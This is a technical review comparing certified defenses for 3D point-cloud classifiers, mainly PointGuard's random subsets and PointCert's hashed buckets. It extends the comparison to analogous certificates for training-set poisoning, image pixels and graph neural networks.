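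Matching clean accuracy is a reasonable basis for the comparison, because a defense shouldn't get credit for robustness gained by making many more mistakes on ordinary clouds. The result of 79% against 0 shows that PointCert certified more points than PointGuard at the settings Zhang and colleagues chose. It gives no information about PointGuard's votes, though, because PointGuard would have scored 0 at 50 points whatever its votes were. A comparison at 20 modified points would be more informative because PointGuard could score above zero, although it would need a margin of 0.81 and PointCert only 0.2.

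So the result depends on whether PointGuard needs subsets of 256 points to be accurate. Liu and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that it does, because with subsets of only 16 points, PointGuard labelled at least 73.4% of the ModelNet40 test clouds correctly with a margin above 0.33.

### Budgets as shares of the cloud

The clouds in the two papers differ in size by a factor of almost five, so it helps to restate the budgets as percentages.

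| | Points changed | Share of the cloud | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard, modified or mixed | 30 of 2,048 | 1.5% | 69.7% |
| PointCert, modified or mixed | 50 of 10,000 | 0.5% | 79% |
| PointGuard, deleted | 50 of 2,048 | 2.4% | 73.4% |
| PointGuard, deleted | 150 of 2,048 | 7.3% | 53.5% |
| PointCert, deleted (calculated) | 100 of 10,000 | 1.0% | 79% |

PointGuard's budget of 30 modified points is nearly three times as large a share of the point cloud as PointCert's budget of 50. With 400 buckets, PointCert can certify at most 100 modified points, or 1% of a 10,000-point cloud, so it could not have matched PointGuard's share.

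Whether the percentage or the absolute number of certified points is more useful depends on the attacker. The percentage is the better guide when someone sticks a patch on an object, because the patch changes a certain share of the surface and so alters more points in a denser scan. The absolute number matters more when someone injects false points into a sensor's output, because they may be able to add only a certain number, however dense the scan is. A denser cloud then makes the defender's task easier.

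We can estimate how Liu and colleagues' PointGuard would perform on denser clouds. Sixteen random points from a cloud of 10,000 should look much like 16 from a cloud of 2,048, since both are sparse samples of the same surface. If the votes stayed the same, the 69.7% of clouds certified against at least 30 modified points would be certified against at least 146. PointCert with 400 buckets cannot certify any cloud against that many. To certify a cloud against 50 modified points, PointGuard would need a margin of only 0.15, so its certified accuracy would be at least 73.4%, compared with PointCert's 79%.

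This estimate suggests that PointCert may have a modest advantage at 50 points and none beyond 100. But nobody has published the experiment, and the estimate assumes that PointGuard's base classifier would be as accurate as in the original tests. Those tests used the full training set, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on half of it.

Zhang and colleagues write that PointCert still outperforms earlier defenses when all the clouds are reduced in size, as they were in earlier work. They give no accuracies and don't state how many buckets PointCert used or how large PointGuard's subsets were. If the subsets again had 256 points, PointGuard could certify at most five modified points in a cloud of 2,048.

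### Attacks designed for voting classifiers

Zhang and colleagues also measured empirical accuracy. They found no attacks designed for PointGuard, PointCert or Gaussian smoothing, so they adapted attacks designed for single networks.

Their addition attack adds one point per round. In each round, it forms the subsets, then uses gradient descent to find the point that would most increase the base classifier's average error if every subset contained it. It then adds this point to the cloud. The attack doesn't limit the point's coordinates, so the point can be far from the object.

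The deletion attack finds the critical points in each subset, which are points whose removal would make the base classifier fail. It then counts how many subsets each point is critical in and deletes the points with the highest counts. The modification attack deletes points this way, then adds the same number with the addition attack.

In tests with up to 600 added or modified points, PointCert was more accurate than PointGuard under every attack except deletion. Zhang and colleagues explain this the same way as the certified results, but subset size again seems to account for much of the difference. After an attacker adds 100 points, at least 300 of PointCert's 400 buckets (75%) contain none of them, compared with only about 8% of PointGuard's subsets of 256 points. With subsets of 25 points, 78% would contain none, almost the same share as for PointCert's buckets if the added points fell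 into them at random.

An attack that targeted the buckets one at a time could probably lower PointCert's accuracy further, so the gap between empirical accuracy and accuracy under the worst attack may be larger for PointCert than for PointGuard.

PointGuard did better than PointCert against the deletion attack, which Zhang and colleagues extended to 7,000 of the 10,000 points. They explain that PointCert's buckets shrink as points are deleted, while PointGuard draws full-size subsets from the points that remain. After 7,000 deletions, an average bucket has only 7.5 points left, but PointGuard can still draw 256. PointGuard would keep this advantage even with a subset size of k = 25, because each vote would still use 25 points, the number the base classifier was trained on.

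The deletion attack also suits PointGuard better than PointCert, which makes PointGuard's result more convincing. In PointGuard, a point may be critical in many subsets, so the attack can find the most damaging points by counting. In PointCert, each point belongs to one bucket and can appear on only one list, so counting can separate critical points from the rest but can't rank them.

At the settings used in this experiment, PointCert can certify at most 200 deletions and PointGuard at most 227, so neither offers any guarantee for the thousands of deletions where PointGuard has an advantage. Deletion attacks are generally weak. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a desk was misclassified after an attacker added 2 points, modified 5 or deleted 185.

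### Other certificates and independent tests

Zhang and colleagues also compared PointCert with a 2022 image defense by Jia and colleagues. Like the method of Levine and Feizi, it votes over random selections of pixels and hides the rest, so it covers only modifications. Zhang and colleagues applied it to point clouds by hiding points instead of pixels. Its certified accuracy was similar to PointGuard's and lower than PointCert's.

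The similarity is unsurprising, because a modified point affects the same share of random selections in both methods. The image method therefore also depends on subset size, as PointGuard does, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many points they kept. They attribute its lower score to random selection itself. At equal subset size, however, random selection certifies more modified points for a given margin than hashed partitioning does, so the number of points kept is a more likely cause.

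No one appears to have independently replicated either system's certified accuracies. Liu, Jia and Gong co-wrote both papers, so the group that designed PointGuard also ran it in the comparison with PointCert. This makes a mistake in running PointGuard less likely, but it also means no outside group has checked the choice of k = 256. Such a check should be feasible, since Zhang and colleagues have published PointCert's code.

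There also appears to be no later certificate for point clouds that covers every combination of added, deleted and modified points. *Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, by Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues, adapted randomized smoothing to a particular family of attacks. Zhang and colleagues cite that work but don't include it in their experiments. The more recent certificate of Zhou and colleagues limits the total distance the points move, not the number of points that change. They compared it with Gaussian smoothing and several defenses without proofs, but not with PointGuard or PointCert.

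## How much accuracy is lost by classifying small subsets?

Both methods lose some accuracy on untampered clouds because the base classifier has to recognize an object from a small fraction of its points. The defender balances this loss against the certified budget by choosing k, the number of points in each PointGuard subset, or m, the number of PointCert buckets.

### Accuracy against budget

Liu and colleagues ran PointGuard on ScanNet with subsets of 8, 16 and 128 points. Smaller subsets gave lower clean accuracy, but certified accuracy then fell to zero more slowly as the number of changed points grew. The results appear only as curves, without stated accuracies. The formulas show how far apart the three settings are for clouds of 2,048 points:

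| Points per subset | Most modified points, unanimous vote | Margin needed for 30 modified points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 169 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 86 | 0.42 |
| 128 | 10 | impossible |

Smaller subsets can enlarge the budgets of easily recognized clouds but reduce accuracy on difficult ones. Suppose a cloud has a margin of 0.5 with subsets of 16 points and 0.3 with subsets of 8. Its budget still rises from 36 modified points to 41, because each modified point affects half as many votes. A harder cloud might have a margin of 0.1 with subsets of 16 points and get the wrong label with subsets of 8, in which case it no longer counts towards certified accuracy at all.

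Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of buckets from 200 to 800, on ModelNet40 and on both versions of ScanObjectNN. They too published only curves. For the scans without background, which have 9,594 points on average, the settings compare as follows:

| Buckets | Average points per bucket | Most added points, unanimous vote | Margin needed for 100 added points |
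|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 24 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 600 | 16 | 300 | 0.33 |
| 800 | 12 | 400 | 0.25 |

A more recent certificate by Zhou and colleagues has a similar trade-off, although it limits how far points move instead of how many change. Their method classifies overlapping groups of points, formed by analysing the frequencies in a cloud's shape. Groups of 256 points gave the highest certified accuracy for small movements, but certified no clouds beyond a distance of about 0.08. Groups of 32 still certified some clouds at 0.14, but with much lower accuracy for small movements. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to less consistent predictions at low resolution, and chose groups of 128 as a compromise.

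### Training on subsets

A network trained only on whole clouds labels small subsets poorly. In PointNet, for example, each pooled feature is a maximum over the points. The largest of 25 values is usually lower than the largest of 10,000, so a small subset produces combinations of features that rarely occur in training.

Liu and colleagues therefore train on subsets, drawing one new random subset from every cloud in each batch. This substantially raised PointGuard's certified accuracy on both their datasets.

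Not everyone who wants to use a classifier is able to retrain it. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between a model provider, such as a large company with plenty of labelled data, and a customer who uses the provider's classifier. They compare three scenarios:

- In Scenario I, the provider trains on whole clouds, and the customer runs PointCert with that classifier unchanged.
- In Scenario II, the provider divides each training cloud into buckets, gives every bucket the label of its cloud, and trains on the buckets.
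- In Scenario III, the provider trains on whole clouds, and the customer adds a second network that fills in each bucket before the classifier labels it.

Certified accuracy was highest in Scenario II and lowest in Scenario I. PointCert's headline result of 79% comes from Scenario II, so it depends on a classifier trained to classify subsets.

### Filling in the missing points

The second network in Scenario III is a point completion network, which takes a sparse set of points and produces a fuller cloud of the same object. To train it, the customer divides whole clouds into buckets, and the network learns to reconstruct each cloud from a single bucket. The quantity to minimize during training has two parts:

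L = L_p + λ·L_c.

The first part, L_p, is the Chamfer distance, which measures how well the completed cloud matches the real one. It is the average distance from each completed point to the nearest real point, plus the average distance from each real point to the nearest completed point. The first average penalizes points in the wrong place, and the second penalizes missing parts of the object. L_p needs no labels.

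A completed cloud can resemble the original and still get the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the term L_c, the average error of the provider's classifier on completed clouds whose labels the customer knows. The weight λ controls how much this error counts.

Zhang and colleagues tried λ = 0 and four values from 0.00005 to 0.05, with 0.0005 as the default. As λ increased, certified accuracy first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the completed clouds, which no longer looked much like the originals at high values. Overfitting may be a more direct cause, since a strange-looking cloud does no harm if the classifier labels it correctly. By default the customer has labels for a quarter of its clouds, or about 1,200 on ModelNet40, and a large λ could lead the network to produce shapes that get the right label only for those clouds. Consistent with this, certified accuracy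 rose when the customer had more labels. It also rose when the completion network had first been trained on eight categories of another shape collection.

Completion doesn't weaken the certificate, because the network fills in each bucket separately. An added point still affects only one bucket and therefore one vote. Completing the whole cloud before dividing it would break the guarantee, since a single changed point could alter every part of the completed cloud.

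Training with L_c requires the gradient of the classifier's error, which the customer can't compute if the classifier is available only through an online interface. Estimating the gradient by sending many slightly different inputs often takes a very large number of queries. Zhang and colleagues use knowledge distillation instead. The customer sends its clouds to the provider's classifier, records the scores for every class, and trains a "student" network to reproduce them. Dividing the scores by 20 before training makes the differences among unlikely classes easier to learn from. The customer then uses the student's gradients to train the completion network. Certified accuracy was similar to that with full access to the classifier and remained high when the student and the original had different architectures.

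This method needs an interface that returns scores, but many return only a label. A simpler approach would need only labels and no completion network. The customer could use the provider's classifier, which is accurate on whole clouds, to label each of its own clouds once, then divide those clouds into buckets and train a new classifier on the buckets. This would amount to Scenario II with a few wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing this approach. It might well outperform completion, since Scenario II outperformed Scenario III, but the customer would have to train a whole classifier.

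### An outside test with 16 points

Levi and Gilboa (2023), in *EPiC*, tested PointGuard as an ordinary ensemble, which combines the predictions of several classifiers to improve accuracy. They measured accuracy but did not compute certificates. For each 1,024-point ModelNet40 cloud, the base classifier, DGCNN, cast 1,000 votes, each on a random subset of 16 points. They trained the network for 7,500 epochs, or passes through the training set.

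| Input to DGCNN | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole cloud | 92.6% |
| Four random subsets of 128 points, predictions averaged | 91.5% |
| 1,000 random subsets of 16 points, majority vote | 89.6% |
| One random subset of 16 points | 80.5% |

Sixteen points, less than 2% of the cloud, are enough to identify an object as one of 40 kinds four times out of five. Scattered points seem particularly informative. Levi and Gilboa also trained networks on compact patches and winding curves of up to 512 neighbouring points, and four random subsets of 128 points gave higher accuracy than four curves. PointGuard and PointCert both use scattered points.

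Reducing the input from a whole cloud to 16 points lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, and voting recovered 9.1 percentage points. Voting corrects mistakes that vary from one subset to the next, but not mistakes the classifier makes on most subsets of a cloud. ModelNet40 has several pairs of similar classes, such as vases and flower pots. If the classifier mistakes a particular flower pot for a vase on most 16-point subsets, more votes won't correct the error.

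These two accuracies also give a rough idea of the margins. When the vote picks the wrong label, the right one has at most half of the votes. So for single subsets to be right 80.5% of the time overall, the right label must receive 84% to 90% of the votes, on average, on the clouds that PointGuard labels correctly. A share of 84% implies a margin of at least 0.68, which would certify 26 modified points out of 1,024 if the vote shares were exact.

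Levi and Gilboa nevertheless judge PointGuard's trade-off to be "significantly inferior in terms of overall accuracy". Their own system, which combines 12 larger subsets of three kinds, reached 93.0% accuracy. They also compared the systems on point clouds with seven kinds of corruption not designed by an attacker. On a scale where the undefended DGCNN has an error of 1, PointGuard's error averaged 0.95 and their system's averaged 0.67.

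Most of that difference comes from scaling and rotating the whole object, two corruptions under which PointGuard made almost twice as many errors as the undefended network. On the four corruptions that add or remove points, PointGuard averaged 0.53 and their system 0.50. PointGuard was also slightly better under small random shifts to every point. The verdict is therefore reasonable for someone who wants general robustness, but PointGuard did nearly as well on the kinds of change its certificate addresses.

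Larger subsets would also weaken the guarantee. In the table, increasing the subset size from 16 to 128 of the 1,024 points raises accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. But with subsets of 128, even a unanimous vote could certify a prediction against at most five modified points, compared with 43 for subsets of 16.

### Why did PointGuard need 256 points?

Zhang and colleagues had to give PointGuard subsets of 256 points to match the clean accuracy of PointCert, whose buckets had about 25. This is puzzling because a hashed bucket resembles a random subset of the same size, so the two methods should have similar clean accuracy when PointGuard's subsets also have about 25 points.

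Sampling the votes, which Zhang and colleagues blame for the lost accuracy, can explain only the cases in which PointGuard abstains because the vote is nearly tied. These abstentions could lower clean accuracy by ten percentage points only if at least a tenth of the test clouds had nearly tied votes, and that many near-ties would be a sign of a weak base classifier.

The original PointGuard experiments also count against this explanation. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of bounds, the same number of votes and even smaller subsets (16 points), yet clean accuracy was only slightly lower than the undefended network's.

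Liu and colleagues also tried 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 votes on ScanNet, and found that the number made little difference once it was large enough. With 1,000 votes, PointGuard abstains whenever the leading labels are within about 14 percentage points of each other, roughly three times the range for 10,000. If abstentions were the main problem, the number of votes should therefore matter a great deal. This evidence is weaker than the clean accuracy at k = 16, though, because Liu and colleagues do not say how many votes were enough.

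Levi and Gilboa's result supports the same conclusion. Their accuracy of 89.6% with 16 points is close to the 89% to 91% that other groups have reported for an undefended PointNet on whole clouds. They used DGCNN, a somewhat stronger network, but Zhang and colleagues found that PointCert performed almost equally well with either network. It therefore seems possible to train a network that votes accurately on very small random subsets, and the networks in the comparison with PointCert may simply have been worse at it.

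A difference in training could explain why. PointCert turns each training cloud into 400 labelled buckets, so one epoch on half of ModelNet40 contains nearly two million examples. PointGuard draws one subset from each cloud, so an epoch contains only about 4,900. If both networks trained for 250 epochs, the number Zhou and colleagues used for their own method, PointGuard's network would have processed 1.2 million subsets in total, fewer than PointCert's did in its first epoch.

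Too little training would probably reduce accuracy most when the subsets are small. Random subsets of 256 points from the same chair look much alike, so a network can learn the shape from a few of them. Subsets of 16 points may have almost nothing visibly in common, so the network needs many more examples to learn which differences to ignore. An undertrained network's clean accuracy would therefore rise steeply with k, as it did in the comparison.

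The 7,500 epochs in Levi and Gilboa's test fit this account. They trained their own networks for 300 epochs. They describe the longer schedule as PointGuard's recommendation, although Liu and colleagues do not specify a number of epochs. If each epoch used one subset per cloud, 7,500 epochs would provide as many examples per cloud as about 19 epochs of PointCert's training.

This explanation is a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues say that they trained and tested PointGuard with the same k, but not how long they trained it. If they also used thousands of epochs, a shortage of examples would be a much less convincing explanation, and the cause might be some other difference in training or in how the software prepared the subsets.

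One could separate the effect of the voting method from that of the training by running the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on buckets on random subsets of 25 points, without retraining it. If the conjecture is right, PointGuard's clean accuracy should then be close to PointCert's. If it stayed much lower, the cause would have to be the sampling or some unnoticed difference between buckets and random subsets.

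The outcome would affect which method to choose. PointCert certified 50 modified points on 79% of the test clouds, which requires a margin of at least 0.5 on each cloud. If random subsets of 25 points produced the same margins, PointGuard would certify at least 114 modified points on those clouds if the vote shares were known exactly, and a little over 100 if they were estimated from 10,000 sampled votes.

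## Do hashing and random sampling compare the same way on other data, and can they be combined?

The choice between PointCert and PointGuard depends partly on whether hashed buckets and random subsets of the same size give equally clear votes. The published point cloud experiments don't show whether they do, but researchers have faced the same choice with training sets, images and graphs.

### Training sets

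For training sets, the random method is the bagging of Jia and colleagues, and the hashed one is Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation.

Chen and colleagues compared the two with the same number and size of subsets. Their test with 60,000 training images and 50 subsets, mentioned earlier, used pictures of clothing from a collection called Fashion-MNIST. Hashed and random subsets gave roughly the same clean accuracy, which supports the assumption that the two kinds of subset are equally informative. Certified accuracy was very different:

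| Pictures added or deleted | Hashed subsets | Random subsets, estimated vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.7% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 86.4% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 84.1% | 58.9% |
| 10 | 82.5% | 52.0% |
| 12 | 79.4% | 0% |

The last column uses the certificate of Jia and colleagues, not the one for fixed random subsets, with an error probability of 0.001. It is low mainly because 50 votes are too few to estimate the vote shares well. The formulas give these budgets for a vote of 90% to 10%, with a fiftieth of the data in each subset:

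| | Added | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hashed subsets | 20 | 10 |
| Random subsets, 50 classifiers | 14 | 8 |
| Random subsets, 200 classifiers | 23 | 17 |
| Random subsets, exact shares | 29 | 25 |

Hashing does better than random sampling with 50 classifiers but worse with 200. This favours hashing for training sets, where each vote needs its own network, but not for point clouds.

The zero in the experiment is harder to explain, because the formula of Jia and colleagues should certify 25 added pictures from 50 unanimous votes at this error probability. The software may have been stricter than the theory requires, in which case every figure in the random column is too low.

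Wang and colleagues also judge hashing to be better, based on published results for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs. With ten tampered examples, hashing certified more than 46% of the test images and random sampling less than 40%. With 20, hashing certified about 34% and random sampling less than 25%. The first hashing figure used 50 subsets and the second used 250. With 250 subsets for both, hashing certified 44.3% and 34.0%, so it stays ahead, but the comparison doesn't control for subset size.

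Wang and colleagues suggest that hashing does better partly because a defender can record exactly which votes each example affects. That can't explain the results for disjoint subsets, whose certificate uses only the vote totals. Differences in subset size and in the number of trained classifiers are more likely causes.

### Pixels and table columns

For images and tables, the random method is Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, which has the same budget for modifications as PointGuard. The partitioning method is Hammoudeh and Lowd's Feature Partition Aggregation, in which a modified pixel or table entry affects only one vote because its position is fixed.

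This removes most of the disadvantage that hashing has on point clouds. In the earlier example with 128 subsets of 16, the partition certifies 51 modified pixels. Random selection certifies 63 with exact shares and 33 with 128 sampled votes. At a margin of 0.25, both methods certify 16 pixels if the shares are exact. At equal subset size, random selection therefore certifies a slightly larger budget, but the partition needs far fewer inference passes.

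The partition may also produce wider margins, because each of its classifiers always receives the same positions and can specialize in them, while the network used for ablation must handle any selection. However, the partition requires training 128 networks instead of one. PointCert can't gain from such specialization.

### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, and a graph neural network labels either individual nodes or the whole graph. An attacker may add or delete edges, inject nodes, or change node features.

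The usual random defense for graphs not only deletes each real edge with some probability but also inserts an edge between each unconnected pair of nodes with another probability. Even a small insertion probability adds many false edges because a graph has so many unconnected pairs. Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, but nearly four million possible pairs. An insertion probability of 0.1 would add about 394,000 false edges, or roughly 50 for every real one. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditVotes* that clean accuracy drops below 50% at this setting.

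GNNCert avoids false edges by hashing the real ones into disjoint groups. It can also hash the node features and combine every edge group with every feature group. With 30 edge groups and 10 feature groups, for example, it would classify 300 subgraphs. Changing one edge would affect 10 of them, and changing one node's features would affect 30.

An injected node is harder to handle because it can bring hundreds of edges, which would fall into many subgraphs. *AGNNCert* replaces each edge with two one-way edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. Graph networks pass information along edges, so an injected node can influence the existing nodes in only one subgraph, however many edges it has. Certified accuracy was about 70% for labelling nodes when 200 edges and nodes were manipulated, and about 60% for labelling whole graphs when ten were manipulated.

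The *AGNNCert* experiments also show a large advantage over a random defense designed for injected nodes. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, report a similar advantage for PGNNCert. This method divides the edges of tampered training graphs in the same two ways and trains a classifier for each group.

However, beating the random defense is not enough to make a certificate for edges useful. A network that uses only node features is immune to changes in the edges, so the certificate must also beat that network's accuracy. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, ran PGNNCert with 60 subgraphs and found that it did worse than such a network on every dataset they tried. Edges add only limited accuracy in the first place. On Cora-ML, the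 network without edges scored 74.0% and a standard graph network 78.8%. On CiteSeer, another citation dataset, the network without edges scored higher, with 70.4% against 67.5%.

*AuditVotes* examines the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in both kinds of defense and adds two steps to reduce it. The first uses node features to repair each noisy or divided graph before the network classifies it. The second discards the network's low-confidence votes. On CiteSeer, the repair step raised the random defense's clean accuracy from 14.7% to 70.9%. With both steps, certified accuracy against up to 20 inserted edges rose from 14.7% to 72.6%, and running time increased by less than 1%. The original defense's clean and certified accuracies were identical, as we would expect if it gave nearly every node the same label.

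The repair step helped GNNCert much less, raising its clean accuracy on Cora-ML by 12.7% and its certified accuracy by 13.9%. Hashing had left more of the graph intact, so there was less to repair. The random defense should also be compared with a network that ignores edges and uses the same node features as the repair. Gosch and colleagues measured 70.4% accuracy for such a network on CiteSeer, which is close to the repaired defense's accuracy, although the training conditions differed.

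On graphs, hashing was more accurate than random noise and needed fewer passes, since the random defenses typically classify thousands of noisy graphs. But the random defense in *AuditVotes* adds false edges instead of drawing small subsets, so the two methods couldn't be compared at the same subset size, and the result isn't evidence against PointGuard's kind of sampling.

### A general theorem for hashed partitions

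Gosch and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers hashed partitions of any kind of data. They divide the data into a part that the attacker cannot change and a set of items that the attacker can change. The hash function may use the first part and the item it is assigning, but no other item from the second part. The certified budget then follows from the same formula as in PointCert, where the attacker can change everything. If a defender copies each item into three subsets, the impact factor τ triples.

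The theorem's guarantee isn't useful if the subsets contain too little information. When Gosch and colleagues divided the training labels of Cora-ML among 80 classifiers, each classifier had about ten labels for seven classes, and the vote's clean accuracy fell to around 40%. When they divided the edges into more than 50 groups, the subgraphs had almost no connections left.

To fix this, they have each classifier predict additional labels and edges from its own share of the data, then retrain it on the enlarged set. This restored clean accuracy to between 70% and 80% in most of their tests. The guarantee still holds because no classifier uses another's share, which is also why Zhang and colleagues could fill in each bucket's missing points separately.

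Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, enrich their subgraphs differently, by adding edges from a list of all possible edges between the nodes, whether or not the graph contains them. The attacker changes only real edges, so the list stays the same, and each changed edge still affects at most one subgraph. Point clouds have no comparable list because a new point can be anywhere.

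### Overlapping subsets without randomness

With subsets of the same size, random sampling tolerates more changes than hashing, but it needs many votes and its certificate has some probability of being wrong. Two methods designed for training sets put each training example in several subsets, as random sampling does, but choose the subsets by hashing. They are easiest to explain with points instead of training examples.

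Wang and colleagues call their design Finite Aggregation. Suppose we want each vote to use a ninth of the cloud. Ordinary hashing would create nine buckets. Finite Aggregation with three copies of each point works as follows:

1. Hash the points into 27 small groups.
2. Arrange the groups in a circle and form 27 subsets, each made of three neighbouring groups.
3. Classify each subset and take the vote.

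Each subset contains a ninth of the points on average, and each point is in three of the 27 subsets. (Wang and colleagues choose the groups for each subset with a fixed pseudorandom pattern, but neighbours make the arithmetic simpler.)

Chen and colleagues call the other design hash bagging. It uses several hash functions, each of which divides the whole cloud into its own set of buckets. Three hash functions with nine buckets each also give 27 subsets, and each point appears in three of them.

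Suppose that in every design two thirds of the subsets vote for chair and one third for stool. In Finite Aggregation, suppose also that the votes around the circle repeat the pattern chair, chair, stool. An added point goes into one group and changes the three neighbouring subsets that contain that group. Two of them vote for chair, so at most two chair votes can switch. In hash bagging, the attacker can search for a point that lands in a bucket that votes for chair under all three hash functions, so three chair votes can switch.

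| Chair against stool | No attack | One added point | Two added points | Certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine hashed buckets | 6–3 | 5–4 | 4–5 | 1 |
| Hash bagging | 18–9 | 15–12 | 12–15 | 1 |
| Finite Aggregation | 18–9 | 16–11 | 14–13 | 2 |

A third point would bring the Finite Aggregation vote to 12–15, so its budget is two. The extra subsets help only because they restrict the attacker. In Finite Aggregation, choosing a point's group fixes all three of its subsets, which leaves only 27 possible combinations. Hash bagging allows 9³ = 729, including every combination in which all three subsets vote chair.

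Finite Aggregation's advantage also depends on where the votes against the winner are on the circle. If the 18 subsets that vote chair were all next to one another, one point could change three of their votes, and the budget would fall to one.

In general, suppose the subsets that contain a certain group give a share a of their votes to the winner and b to the rival. Adding or deleting a point in that group can reduce the margin by at most

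(1 + a − b)/m,

where m is the number of buckets that ordinary hashing would use. In the example this is (1 + 2/3 − 1/3)/9, or 4/27. If every affected subset votes for the winner, the loss is 2/m, the same as with ordinary hashing. If the dissent is evenly spread, a − b equals the overall margin, and the loss is smaller. The certificate adds up the largest losses that r points could cause.

As the number of copies of each point grows, Finite Aggregation approaches random sampling in which each point enters a subset with probability 1/m. It therefore gains some of the advantage of random sampling, and its certificate still has no probability of error. Its theorem doesn't capture the full advantage, because it adds up the losses from new points without accounting for the subsets they may share.

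The gains were modest in practice. Wang and colleagues compared 50 disjoint subsets of CIFAR-10 with 1,600 overlapping ones of the same average size. With ten tampered examples, certified accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, while clean accuracy barely changed. The new certificate raised the budget for 38% of the test images, by an average of 1.2 examples. The largest gain in any of their experiments was 4.8 percentage points, on traffic signs. Each improvement required training 32 times as many networks.

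Chen and colleagues designed hash bagging to let the defender choose the number of subsets and their size independently, whereas in ordinary hashing one determines the other. Their experiments agree with the example above, since certified robustness was highest when each training example was in exactly one subset and declined slightly when subsets overlapped.

### What would carry over to point clouds

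Wang and colleagues tested Finite Aggregation on images, and Chen and colleagues tested hash bagging on images and tables. Neither group tested point clouds, although Zhang and colleagues adapted an ablation defense from pixels to points. Both hash-based certificates would hold for points without a new proof, because they depend only on how many votes each changed item can affect.

Finite Aggregation would take much less computation for point clouds than for training sets, because the extra votes require no extra training. With PointCert's 400 buckets and eight copies of each point, it would need 3,200 forward passes on about 25 points each, fewer than PointGuard's default of 10,000. A network trained on PointCert's buckets should work unchanged, since the subsets would be about the same size.

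The formulas show how much there is to gain. In the earlier PointCert example, 330 of 400 buckets voted chair, 40 stool and 30 for other labels. For the same vote shares and 10,000 points, the budgets would be:

| | Added | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| PointCert | 145 | 72 |
| Finite Aggregation, at most | 168 | 84 |
| Random subsets of 25, exact shares | about 220 | about 178 |

Even if the dissenting votes were spread perfectly evenly, Finite Aggregation would close only about a third of the gap to random sampling for added points and about a tenth for modified ones. As in PointCert, a modified point can change twice as many votes as an added one.

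Hash bagging wouldn't increase PointCert's budget. With three hash functions, the gap of 290 votes would grow to 870, but each added point could narrow it by six votes instead of two, so the budget would still be 145. Hash bagging could still make the result depend less on the choice of hash function, because chance differences between the three sets of buckets would partly cancel out.

Defenses for training sets have one advantage that doesn't carry over to point clouds. An attacker who tampers with a training set must use the same changes against every test input. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate how many predictions one attack can change at once, instead of assuming the worst for each prediction separately. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment with 12 changes, this raised hashing's certified accuracy from 79.4% to 81.2%. An attacker can alter each point cloud differently, so the worst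 case for point clouds should be calculated separately for each prediction.

The confidence filter that Lai and colleagues use for graphs looks easier to transfer. PointCert could ignore buckets whose labels have low confidence scores. An attacker could turn an ignored bucket into a vote for the rival, but that narrows the gap by only one vote, and the existing formula already allows for two. If the filter removed 20 chair votes, 30 stool votes and all 30 votes for other labels in the example, chair would lead by 310 to 10, and the budget for added points would rise from 145 to 150. If it removed only 20 chair votes, the budget would fall to 135. So the filter would help only if the network tends to be less confident when it is wrong, which a defender could check on clean clouds before using the filter.

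## Can point-count certificates cover small shifts of every point?

When a scanner adds a tiny error to every coordinate, or an attacker nudges every point, PointGuard and PointCert count every point as modified, however small the shift. At their default settings, PointGuard can certify at most 86 modified points out of 2,048 and PointCert at most 100 out of 10,000, so neither certificate applies. Denipitiyage and colleagues count the small cubes of space that an attack touches rather than the points it modifies, but a shift of every point touches every occupied cube.

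The one exception, as with rotation, is moving the whole cloud in one direction, which doesn't change PointGuard's label if the base classifier ignores position. This exception doesn't apply to PointCert because of its hash. When each point moves in its own direction, neither method's guarantee applies, although the votes may well stay the same.

### Certifying total displacement with Gaussian noise

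Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise is designed for small movements. The defender adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies of the cloud and returns the most frequent label. The certificate holds up to a limit on total displacement, the square root of the sum of the squared distances that the points move. If each of n points moves by e, the total is e√n.

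Schuchardt and Günnemann give the certified radius for point clouds as

σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the winning label's share of the votes over all possible noisy copies. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is 0 at a share of 50%, 1.28 at 90% and 2.33 at 99%. With σ = 0.25 and a share of 90%, the label is safe against any total displacement below 0.32. In a cloud of 1,024 points, every point could move by 0.01.

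The certificate works because a noisy copy of the original cloud could almost as easily have come from the slightly shifted one. This requires both clouds to have the same number of points. Adding noise to 2,048 points never produces a cloud of 2,049, so after an addition or deletion, no noisy copy of one cloud could have come from the other.

In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023), the technique kept fairly high accuracy on ModelNet40. Clean accuracy was 88% for PointNet and 90.4% for DGCNN with σ = 0.05. It fell to 75.5% and 79.9% with σ = 0.25, but the certified displacements reached 0.8.

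Even modest changes to a whole object can produce large displacements. The ModelNet40 clouds in the earlier work of Schuchardt and Günnemann have an average norm of 19.17, so enlarging a typical cloud by 1% displaces its points by a total of 0.19. Rotation is a bigger problem than scaling, and with σ = 0.1 the ordinary certificate covered almost no clouds that had been slightly perturbed and then rotated by two degrees. When the base classifier ignored rotation and the certificate took this into account, the rotation made almost no difference.

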